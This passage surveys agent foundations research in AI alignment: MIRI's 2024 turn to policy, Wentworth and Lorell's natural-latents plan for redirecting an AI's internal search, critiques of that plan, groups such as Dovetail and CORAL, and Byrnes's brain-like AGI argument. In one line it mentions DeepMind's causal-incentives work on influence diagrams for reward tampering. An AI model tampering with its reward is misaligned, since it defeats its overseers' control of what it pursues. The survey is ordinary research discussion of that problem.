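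MIRI no longer leads the research it started. In 2024 it prioritized policy and public communication and stopped supporting its agent foundations team, whose members were to continue independently. Yudkowsky and Soares now spend much of their effort warning the public about superhuman AI. Their change of course reflects doubt that the theory could be ready in time. This objection differs from Dewey's and Ngo's, and someone who holds it can still believe that the problem needs a theory.

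Wentworth and Lorell continue to work on natural latents and what should come after them. In *The Plan*, they hope researchers will use the results to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. Researchers would then look through those concepts for a good target and redirect the AI's own search towards it. Wentworth and Lorell accept part of Barnett's argument, since they expect a trained system to contain useful concepts already. They want the theory to help identify the right concept and connect it to what the system pursues.

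If powerful AI arrives soon, they expect to hand some of this work to AI systems. They think human understanding would still limit progress, because people would have to tell real advances from convincing nonsense.

The reader who thought people extend their values in ways that depend on human minds doubted that the last part of the plan would work. On that view, the AI would need an indirect target such as coherent extrapolated volition. The reader didn't expect an AI to form that concept without being taught it, and couldn't see how anyone would then direct the AI's search towards it. The reader also criticised the method behind natural latents as a jump from a few examples to a general theory, and recommended studying many particular concepts in detail first.

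Other groups work on related questions. Dovetail, a small research group, studies the mathematics of AI agents, and Kosoy's group, CORAL, continues to develop its own approach. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a working group on causal incentives among the safety teams at Google DeepMind. Research on causal incentives includes the influence diagrams for reward tampering and is probably the part of the theory most closely tied to a major AI developer.

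Researchers in agent foundations don't agree about what kind of subject it is. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as not really mathematics and not really science. A sympathetic response, *agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, endorses Dovetail's aim of understanding AI deeply through mathematics instead of only following experimental results. It also notes that the discussion of Altair's essay had not settled what the field is.

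A critic in that discussion compared agent foundations to string theory, which concerns scales that physicists cannot reach by experiment. The critic argued that agent foundations researchers study idealised superintelligent systems, fit their theories to people and existing AI, and make no testable predictions about current or near-future systems.

That is a fair description of infra-Bayesian physicalism and much of the work on AIXI, but less so of the work on values. Parisini and colleagues applied their measure to real models, and Lang and colleagues' results yield predictions about systems trained on human feedback. The critic could reasonably answer that nobody has yet tested the most general claims, such as the claim that natural latents exist for friendship or consent.

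Steven Byrnes (2026) argues in his December review, *My AGI safety research*, that human intelligence comes mainly from a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. Nobody currently knows how it works, but in the 2025 edition he predicted that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or invent something similar, and that this will lead to superintelligence.

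Byrnes's view weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute about language models. GPT-4 picked up human judgements by learning from human writing. A system with a brain-like algorithm might learn mostly from its own experience and start without those judgements, so Barnett's argument would not apply to it. The behaviour of language-model agents in 2026 would also reveal little about what such a system would pursue. If its designers also reproduced the mechanisms behind human social motives, its values might extend to new situations more as ours do, which the reader of *The Plan* thought other AI systems' values would not.
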